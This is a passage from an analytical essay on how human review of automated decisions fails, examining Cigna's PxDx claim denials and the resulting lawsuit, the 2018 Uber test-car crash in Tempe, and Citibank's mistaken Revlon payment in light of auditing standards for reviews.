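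Most of the denials may have been correct. PxDx applies published policies to routine tests, and Cigna cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine against vitamin D testing without a specific diagnosis. But no error rate seems to be public. Cigna's doctors could have estimated one by reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials for 15 minutes each, with the patients' records open. This would have taken 100 hours, the same time they apparently spent signing all 300,000, and measured the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. The audit would not have given each patient a doctor's decision, but it would have let Cigna judge how reliable its list was.

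### Who made the decision?

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Their case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, depends partly on a promise in Cigna's policies that a medical director decides what is medically necessary. This raises the question of whether the director has decided if software picks out the claim and the director only submits the result.

A medical director who knows nothing about a patient beyond two codes can't decide whether that patient is an exception to Cigna's coverage policy. Doctors do regularly rely on guidelines that other doctors wrote, and Cigna says its policies rest on peer-reviewed research, so the director is arguably adopting medical thinking that took place when the policy was written. But the policy is about a test, and somebody still has to decide whether it fits the patient in each claim.

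Cigna argued that, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system and were therefore making the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of its plans in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025), even though he assumed, without deciding, that he had to give it the most deference the law allows. He held that the plain language of the plan doesn't let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

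The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which courts generally take the plaintiffs' allegations as true and ask whether they would amount to a breach of the law. He did not find that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. If Cigna can prove that its doctors read each claim and formed their own view, the holding may not help the plaintiffs much.

Drozd also dismissed a good deal of the case:

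- All six plaintiffs lost their claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to the particular service.
- Three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost their other claims as well. A Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had not handled their denials, and they had no evidence against this.
- Randall Rentsch lost his claim under California law because he had sued too late. Cigna had mentioned PxDx in a denial letter to him in 2016.

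Two claims survived. Three plaintiffs allege that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and two of them also have a claim under California's unfair competition law. They can win on these without showing that Cigna should have paid for any particular test. Drozd treated the promised review as something a member can sue over in its own right, and said that the law would allow an injunction against the way Cigna handles claims. However, three of the six people who sued over PxDx were apparently wrong in thinking their medical claims had gone through it, which suggests that patients can tell little from a refusal about who or what made it.

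In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on some of Rentsch's laboratory tests and on services for another plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, but denied, as it does on its web page, that PxDx is an "algorithm". A program that looks up two codes in a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The label matters little because the plan promised a medical director, and PxDx is not a medical director under either description.

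In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation in the ProPublica article that PxDx allowed it to "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". This is awkward for Cigna because he also said in the article that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. The plaintiffs would argue that the medical director was there to decide whether Cigna had a right to deny a claim.

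On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reported for Law360. They argue that Cigna treated everyone's claims the same way. Cigna had already objected in the scheduling report that the reasons for denial differ "from claim to claim". The two positions are legally compatible, because the reasons can vary even when the process doesn't. Cigna's objection is still odd, because the company is accused of not reviewing claims individually.

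The lawyers may already have the evidence that could settle the dispute about time. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the parties proposed that Cigna respond to the class motion by 11 January 2027 and that the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

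### Would a fast click comply with state law?

The state-law part of the case rests on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code. Under this rule, only a licensed physician or health care professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. (California's newer law on the subject, SB 1120, took effect in 2025, after Cigna had refused the named plaintiffs' claims.)

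The rule is easy to satisfy if read literally. It covers who may refuse a claim and what they must be competent to do, but not what they must read, how long they must take or whether they must use their competence at all. Cigna's medical directors are licensed physicians, so one who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can still satisfy it.

Drozd read it differently. Taking the allegations as true, he concluded that the algorithm was refusing the claims, and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. He didn't say how much time would be enough, so it's unclear whether thirty seconds with the two codes would pass, or whether even five minutes would. He also didn't discuss the rule's reference to "requests for authorization", although Cigna insists in public that PxDx is not prior authorisation, because it starts only after the patient has been treated.

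Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California rule, as it does many state laws that touch employee benefit plans. Drozd disagreed, because ERISA allows states to regulate insurance. He reasoned that under the rule Californians can no longer choose insurance that leaves these decisions to someone or something other than a clinician in return for a lower premium. In effect, the state requires everyone to buy the review, so it would be strange if a signature alone satisfied the rule.

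Two other state rules focus more on how claims are reviewed than on who reviews them. California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica he found it hard to imagine how a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's law on employer health plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator said this would be difficult for a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". A batch signature violates the Maryland rule most clearly, because a doctor can't be flexible about a case without knowing anything that distinguishes it from the other 49 in the batch.

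Both rules are hard to enforce from outside, though, because "thorough" and "flexible" describe how a doctor thinks, and the patient sees only a signed letter. A rule requiring the director to open the patient's records before denying a claim would be easier to check, because the insurer's computers could log whether the director opened them and for how long. But the doctor who turned down van Terheyden's appeal would probably have met that requirement.

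## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

Unlike a Cigna denial, which could not go out until a doctor clicked to approve it, a self-driving test car keeps moving whether or not the person in the driver's seat is looking. When its software makes a mistake, that person may have only a few seconds to notice.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car being tested by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo XC90, was under the control of Uber's own automated driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated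 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its software did and a camera had filmed Vasquez, so the investigators could compare the software's actions with hers.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
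|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classed as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classed as an unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classed as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
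| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| about 1 | Braking on hold | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's class, as it did each time it switched Herzberg from "vehicle" to "unknown object" or "bicycle". It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Taken together, the positions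 the sensors detected would have shown a person walking steadily across the road.

Uber's engineers deliberately programmed the software to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and the delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. The car gave no signal that the delay had begun, so the operator had no way of knowing that braking depended on them while the car traveled about 60 feet.

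After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. If it was too late, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg already in the next lane and nothing blocking the view. By the NTSB's reckoning, full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. (This looks cautious. The NTSB counted back the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop from 44 mph, but a braking car covers only about half the distance of one that keeps its speed. Full braking a little more than one second before impact might have been enough.)

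Herzberg wore a dark coat, and on the car's video she appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving toward the spot saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test is weak evidence of what a driver at 44 mph would notice. The NTSB's own estimate requires a sighting distance of only about 243 feet.

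A weakness in the estimate is that it describes an ordinary driver, who brakes on seeing a person in the road. A test operator also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to step in when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had made an error or misclassified something. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, which looked at material on how companies prepared their drivers, found the circumstances in which Uber wanted them to take over "somewhat unclear". An operator who waited for the car to react would have used up part of the available time. Even so, two to four seconds is much longer than the roughly one second Vasquez had.

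The safety operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap of the test route.

Streaming records show a television programme playing on Vasquez's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58, after the car had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, so the programme must have started before the car left Uber's premises. Vasquez therefore seems to have arranged before the drive not to watch the road, unlike the people in the first section's vigilance experiments, who tried to watch and gradually failed. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and that description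 may also be right. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and doing so without a disaster may have made watching television seem safe.

### What Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to drive, and the other used a laptop to record odd software behavior. Then Uber installed a tablet that let the driver record events with one or two touches, and it dropped the second person. The company told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

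The NTSB thought the tablet made recording simpler, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to do it. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver of what the job was. Vasquez probably would not have watched a television programme for 40 minutes beside a colleague.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result,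 but when a British research group recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

Uber had resolved the incompatibility by December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority.

### Rules that nobody checked

Uber had answered the seven questions about review scope better than Michigan or Cigna. The operator had to watch the whole drive. She had the best evidence available, the view through the windscreen, and could take over without anyone's agreement by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phones. Their training lasted at least three weeks and included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, so a pedestrian away from a crosswalk should not have been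 a surprise.

The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for the operator to take control. A camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

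Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks still caught 18 operators using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody knows how much video the supervisors watched, so the count can't be turned into a rate, but managers should have realized from it that the ban was not working by itself.

Proper checks would have been cheap. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. If every supervisor had looked at ten random stills per operator each week, that would have been some 160 pictures. Ten random stills from Vasquez's last trip would, on average, have shown her looking down in three or four of them, and the chance that all ten showed her looking elsewhere is under 2%. (Nobody has established that her earlier shifts were similar.)

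Vasquez's duty was clear, but she wasn't performing it, so the crash counts partly against the hypothesis that reviews weaken because their scope is undefined. Defining a reviewer's task achieves little if nobody checks whether the reviewer performs it, which is the subject of the seventh question.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing factors on Uber's side:

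- inadequate safety risk assessment procedures
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

The NTSB attributed all three to the inadequate safety culture of Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department and had made its head of operations responsible for safety as well. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

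The NTSB named the operator's failure as the cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors. A specialist argues on the website Visual Expert that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise automation. The two can be reconciled, because people generally do watch reliable machines poorly and this operator was also, on the NTSB's evidence, watching television. But it is fair to object to separating the cause from the contributing factors, since news reports tend to mention only the cause.

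### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the image to blame. When an automated system fails, the public and the courts may blame the person nearest to the failure, who had only limited control over it, while the system and its designers largely escape responsibility.

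Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The Three Mile Island control room had no direct gauge for the critical water level, so operators made wrong decisions from misleading readings, and early headlines blamed human error. Operators are not always blamed, however. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents came to light after months of inquiry. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a sudden and very public accident.

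Elish records that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. A year after the crash, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter gives no reasons. In it she also asked for an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen, because the video probably didn't show the events accurately.

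The local office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and no prosecutor charged the company.

The criminal blame fell on the nearest person, but Elish's concept also requires that the blame was misplaced, which is harder to show. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had accurate information in front of her and full power to act on it. She knew the rule about phones, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of training. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions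 whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly, but she would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching.

Elish wrote when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the tablet that was part of her job. Vasquez told investigators it was the tablet, but the tablet's log shows that she didn't touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program that Uber's employees used, on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's own software distracted her, and Uber bears more of the blame. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so this account was never tested at trial.

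The defence also said that with one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". This is the better argument for Elish's side because it doesn't depend on excusing Vasquez. Attentive driving would probably have saved Herzberg. Simulations suggest that the Volvo's own brakes, or software that remembered where she had been, would also have saved her. Uber had full control over the brakes and the software, and it could have made attentive driving more likely by keeping a second person in the car or watching the video. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the operators' task would be.

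Vasquez deserved blame for looking away, but Uber deserved at least as much for running a car in which one person looking away could be enough to kill someone, without planning for such lapses by her or any other operator. The concept fits the prosecutions well because only Vasquez was charged, but it fits the NTSB's investigation much less well because most of the findings concern the company and the regulators.

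Owners of ordinary cars can also face criminal charges over crashes involving automated driving systems. In December 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a red light in California and killed two people, and prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. According to NHPR, this appears to be the first felony case against a motorist using a partially automated system.

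### A second operator and a chime

Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had removed the one-second hold on braking, and the car would now brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. The software also kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the moment of the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

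Uber also changed how it supervised its operators. Two people rode in each car again, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to record anything. Nobody drove for more than four hours per shift. Operators signed the phone policy individually. A new camera tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the clip.

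The NTSB doesn't say how many seconds "several" meant, so it's unclear whether the chime would have prevented the crash. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her three more to look up, see Herzberg and brake, which might have been enough. A chime after five seconds would have sounded at about the moment she looked up anyway. The report to the supervisor would probably have helped more. With a three-second threshold, the system would have sent seven reports in just the last three minutes before the crash, and a supervisor would presumably have called her long before her 74th lap.

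The NTSB said only that the second operator and the attention monitoring begin to address the failures of oversight. It gave no figures for how often operators looked away before and after the change, although the cameras could have supplied them. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who worked in pairs made as many errors as those who worked alone, so two people watching the same thing may not catch much more than one. The case for a second person in a test car is mainly that a colleague would notice if the operator were watching a television programme, whether or not that colleague would spot a pedestrian sooner.

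Lower speed probably did as much as either measure. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph, which leaves more room for error by an inattentive operator or slow software. Pennsylvania included a speed threshold in its voluntary guidance in July 2018, under which companies testing above 25 mph had to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. All six companies testing there at the time of the NTSB's report had applied for permits and used two people.

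Arizona had changed nothing by then for test cars with a person inside, so another company could have tested there the same way Uber had. Federal guidance only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' engagement. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to better detect whether drivers of partly automated cars were paying attention and to warn those who weren't. Most had replied with plans by the end of 2019.

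According to Elish, Google's self-driving project had decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of a car that drives itself until something difficult happens and then hands over to a person, so it changed its focus. Dropping that design avoids relying on a monitor who may be inattentive, but the software then has to be good enough to drive without one, and Uber's was not in March 2018.

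## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment and the audit rules for human review

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. Citibank already required three people to approve a loan payment, but on 11 August 2020 it sent about $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It had meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest.

Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank sued. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan tried the case without a jury, and in his findings of February 2021 he traced the payment through the bank. Unlike the operator in Tempe, all three people looked at the payment, but they let it through because they misunderstood the same screen.

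### Three boxes on a screen

Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to Revlon in 2016. It collected Revlon's payments and passed each lender its share. In August 2020 a few of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon was to pay all the lenders the interest owed so far. The principal was not due until 2023.

Flexcube, the bank's loan software, had no easy way to do this. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, so that the program would calculate each lender's interest, and then divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. Otherwise, the program would send the principal to the lenders.

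They did this on a screen with several boxes, each with a space for an account number. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to tick three of them, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account in all three. The employee who keyed in the payment ticked only PRINCIPAL.

Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed the entries, and an approver gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked in India for the contractor Wipro, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that the PRINCIPAL box was enough to stop the principal from being paid out, an easy mistake given its label. The manager had considered that risk, since his approval email included the words "Principal is going to wash," but he was wrong about how to prevent it.

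When the checker went to release the payment, a warning appeared: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." He clicked yes to continue.

The warning did not include an amount, or any sign of whether the money was interest, principal or both. Interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same words would have appeared if the maker had ticked all three boxes. A warning is informative only if it is more likely to appear when something is wrong, and this one would have appeared either way. The checker gave the correct answer to the question on his screen. (Prompts that come up whatever the user does soon lose their meaning, and people who approve the actions of AI coding agents see far more of them than a loan clerk does.)

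Staff noticed the missing money the next day during a routine review of the previous day's transactions. The manager at first reported a software fault because he still thought the entries were right.

### Why a third reviewer added so little

If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and their lapses are independent, one reviewer misses 20% of errors and three together miss 0.8%. But if one error in ten comes from a belief that all the reviewers share and that keeps them from catching it, the three together miss at least 10%. These numbers are invented, but at any error rate, adding reviewers who share the belief won't catch the errors it causes.

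| Reviewers | Missed, if lapses are unrelated | Missed, if 10% of errors rest on a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |

The right-hand column never drops below 10%, however many people the bank adds. The effect on the catch rate is the same whether reviewers share an error with the program, as Michigan's investigators did, or with each other, as Citibank's did. Only a check that doesn't depend on the shared belief can help, such as comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due. A person or a program could do that without knowing anything about the boxes.

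### The lenders' two years with the money

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The ten asset managers who kept the money argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and had no reason to believe that a bank as sophisticated as Citibank would make such a large mistake. Judge Furman accepted the argument under a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if it had no notice of the mistake.

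Citibank's messages to the lenders mentioned only interest, which might have put the lenders on notice of the mistake. But according to Lowenstein Sandler (2021), another law firm, in a note to its clients, the judge observed that the bank put its wires through rigorous checks and had no comparable controls over payment notices. He recommended that banks create a standard notice. A clear notice would have been an easy safeguard, because it would have let the lenders catch the bank's mistake.

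On 8 September 2022 the federal appeals court in New York vacated the district court's decision in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022). Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the debt "was not due for another three years", so the lenders could not rely on the discharge-for-value doctrine, Lincoln Daily News reported. The court also held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that a reasonable investor would have asked questions. Leval called the earlier result a "huge windfall" for the lenders, according to Hill (2022) in *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

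Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automation would have helped if it included a rule such as "block any payout larger than the amount the borrower has sent us". Automating only the entry of the payment might not have helped, because the same three people would have approved a program's mistake about the boxes for the same reason they approved the maker's.

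### Human review as something auditors test

The courts had to decide who could keep the money, not how good a three-person check should be. Company auditors do judge such checks, within limits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of an American public company to assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an independent auditor must also give an opinion on them. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for those auditors and inspects their work.

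A control here is anything that prevents a mistake in the accounts or finds it in time. Auditors distinguish three sorts by how much of the work a person does:

- A manual control is a person's work, such as a manager approving a purchase or a clerk reconciling the cash book with the bank statement.
- An automated control works alone, like the program in the imaginary accounts office that refuses an invoice without an order number.
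- A mixed control, which auditors usually call an IT-dependent manual control, is a person's review of something a computer produced, such as a finance manager going through a report of overdue debts.

Citibank's check was a mixed control, because the reviewers judged the payment from what Flexcube showed them.

Automated and manual controls need different tests. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control, generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that relies on an individual, provided that the IT general controls behind it work. These controls govern who can use or change programs and data. The reasoning is presumably that a program that blocks a bad invoice today will block the same invoice tomorrow unless somebody alters it. A person may not catch it both times, so PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered AS 2110, requires auditors who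 rely on manual controls to test whether staff apply them consistently.

For a mixed control, the auditor has to test both a manager's review and the controls over the report being reviewed. If a report of overdue debts leaves out a subsidiary, a finance manager can study it for an hour and find nothing wrong. The PCAOB's inspectors found that some audit firms had tested the review but neglected the controls over the report, for example by never examining the query that extracted the data.

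Controls can also be preventive, if they stop a mistake before it happens, or detective, if they find it afterwards. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* suggests the term "detecto-preventive" for human review of a machine's decision before it takes effect, since the reviewer has to notice the error and also stop it. Either part can fail alone: the Citibank checker had full authority to stop the payment but didn't notice the error, while Uber's operator noticed the pedestrian too late to intervene.

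### How precise must a review be?

Much of the checking inside a company consists of a manager looking over figures and asking about any that seem odd. Auditors call these checks management review controls. A manager can do this diligently every month and still be unable to find a serious mistake if the figures are too coarse or the manager asks only about very large differences. So the auditor has to decide whether the review is precise enough to catch a material misstatement, which is roughly one big enough to matter to an investor.

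PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) lists six factors that affect precision. Most of the examples after each factor are simplified ones from an ordinary company.

1. The objective of the review. A procedure meant to prevent or detect misstatements is generally more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences. A manager who writes "higher due to seasonality" beside a figure has explained it, perhaps wrongly.
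2. The level of aggregation. Revenue by product line reveals more than total revenue.
3. Consistency of performance. A routine monthly review is more precise than a sporadic one.
4. Correlation to the relevant assertion, meaning the particular claim in the accounts that might be false. A clerk who confirms that customers owe the recorded amounts won't find out that some of them can't pay.
5. Predictability of expectations. A reviewer knows what the rent should be this month, but can only guess at the legal fees.
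6. Criteria for investigation. The closer the threshold for asking questions is to the size of a material error, the more the review will miss.

Reviewers can miss large errors if they check only totals or if their threshold for investigating is too high. For example, a company might have four branches that each spend $5 million a month. If one branch records a $400,000 bill twice in March and another forgets a $380,000 bill, total expenses are $20,000 too high. That is 0.1% of $20 million, too little for anyone reviewing the total to investigate, but the errors at the two branches are 8% and 7.6%. Reviewing each branch would still miss them if the chief financial officer told reviewers to investigate only differences above $900,000, because an error of $1 million would be material. Under that rule, all four branches could be wrong by $800,000 in the same direction, $3.2 million in all, and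 no reviewer would have to investigate.

The PCAOB also expects the auditor to understand the steps the reviewer takes to investigate a difference, who the reviewer is, how often the review happens and what information it uses. The reviewer must have the necessary authority and competence. These requirements cover most of the seven questions about review scope in some form, but they don't include how long a review takes. An auditor would presumably notice a review that took 1.2 seconds, but has no stated reason to ask about its length.

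### What a signature proves

In the same alert, the PCAOB's staff wrote that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

AS 2201 ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor does the review again and compares results. Asking people is not sufficient on its own. For the company with four branches, the auditor would take the information that a branch controller had for a given month, work out which differences needed explaining, and check whether the controller had picked out the same ones and found their causes. The auditor would also read the notes of the controller's meetings with the chief financial officer.

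Under PCAOB rules, an auditor also can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, because there may have been no errors to catch. The severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably get past the control, whether or not anything has. Managers in the accounts office described in the first section took a long run of approvals as proof that the payments were sound, which an auditor following these rules could not do.

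Re-performance reveals little about a reviewer's catch rate when errors are rare. If 2% of invoices are wrong and the auditor re-performs 25 approvals, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains no wrong invoice. The auditor still learns whether the clerk opened the documents and followed the steps. Airport security tests the catch rate more directly by planting known threats among the real bags.

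Auditors can also approve controls without checking them properly. The PCAOB's inspectors looked at 309 combined audits of accounts and controls in 2010, and in 46 of them (15%) the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. In 39 of those, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. One team tested some highly subjective controls three to six months before the year end, then updated the results only by asking generally whether anything had changed. Another used the internal auditors' work on revenue without repeating any of it. Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*, written by lawyers who met a PCAOB board member, explains that inspectors choose audits by risk and not at random. The 15% figure therefore probably overstates the rate across all audits.

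### The Revlon check, factor by factor

The PCAOB's factors apply to financial reporting, not to how a bank releases a wire, and Alert No. 11 is staff guidance for auditors. Nobody in the Revlon litigation accused Citibank of breaking these rules. The factors are still useful for analyzing the three-person check, because it looks strong on paper.

| Factor | The check on the Revlon payment |
|---|---|
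| Objective | Strong: to stop a wrong payment before it left |
| Level of aggregation | Strong: one transaction |
| Consistency | Strong: three people had to agree |
| Correlation | Weak: reviewers checked how the maker had set one box, not where the money would go |
| Predictability of expectations | Strong but unused: staff knew that about $7.8 million should leave |
| Criteria for investigation | Apparently none that concerned the amount |

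The fifth row is the most striking. Citibank had an exact expected amount to check against, which a finance manager reviewing legal fees would usually lack. The payment was more than a hundred times too large. Under a rule to query any difference over 1% of the interest, or $78,000, the difference would have been more than 11,000 times the threshold. Flexcube must have held the amounts, since it sent the wires, but the warning didn't show them. It is less clear whether the staff could easily have called up the total before release.

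The reviewers had plenty of authority and enough people, but they checked the wrong thing. They relied on the box to decide whether the principal was going to the wash account. Nobody asked them how much money was about to leave the bank, which they could not have determined from the box alone.

The case doesn't fit the idea that reviews weaken when their scope is vague, because Citibank had defined who reviewed what and in which order, and its manual contained the correct instruction. The reviewers don't seem to have become careless either, but they had no check on their understanding of the screen. An auditor who re-performed the task using the manual would probably have found the mistake in an earlier payment of the same type, if there had been one. An auditor who relied on the staff to explain the procedure would have adopted their mistaken belief.

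Financial reporting rules might not have caught the problem. Citibank discovered the error within a day, long before it had to publish accounts, and if it then recorded the money as a claim on the lenders, those accounts could still have been correct. The rules cover unauthorised use or disposal of a company's assets only where it could cause a material misstatement, and they accept timely detection instead of prevention. A reconciliation the next morning is timely for quarterly accounts, but it came a day too late to stop a wire to ten asset managers who did not want to return the money.

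### Does a specified review turn into paperwork?

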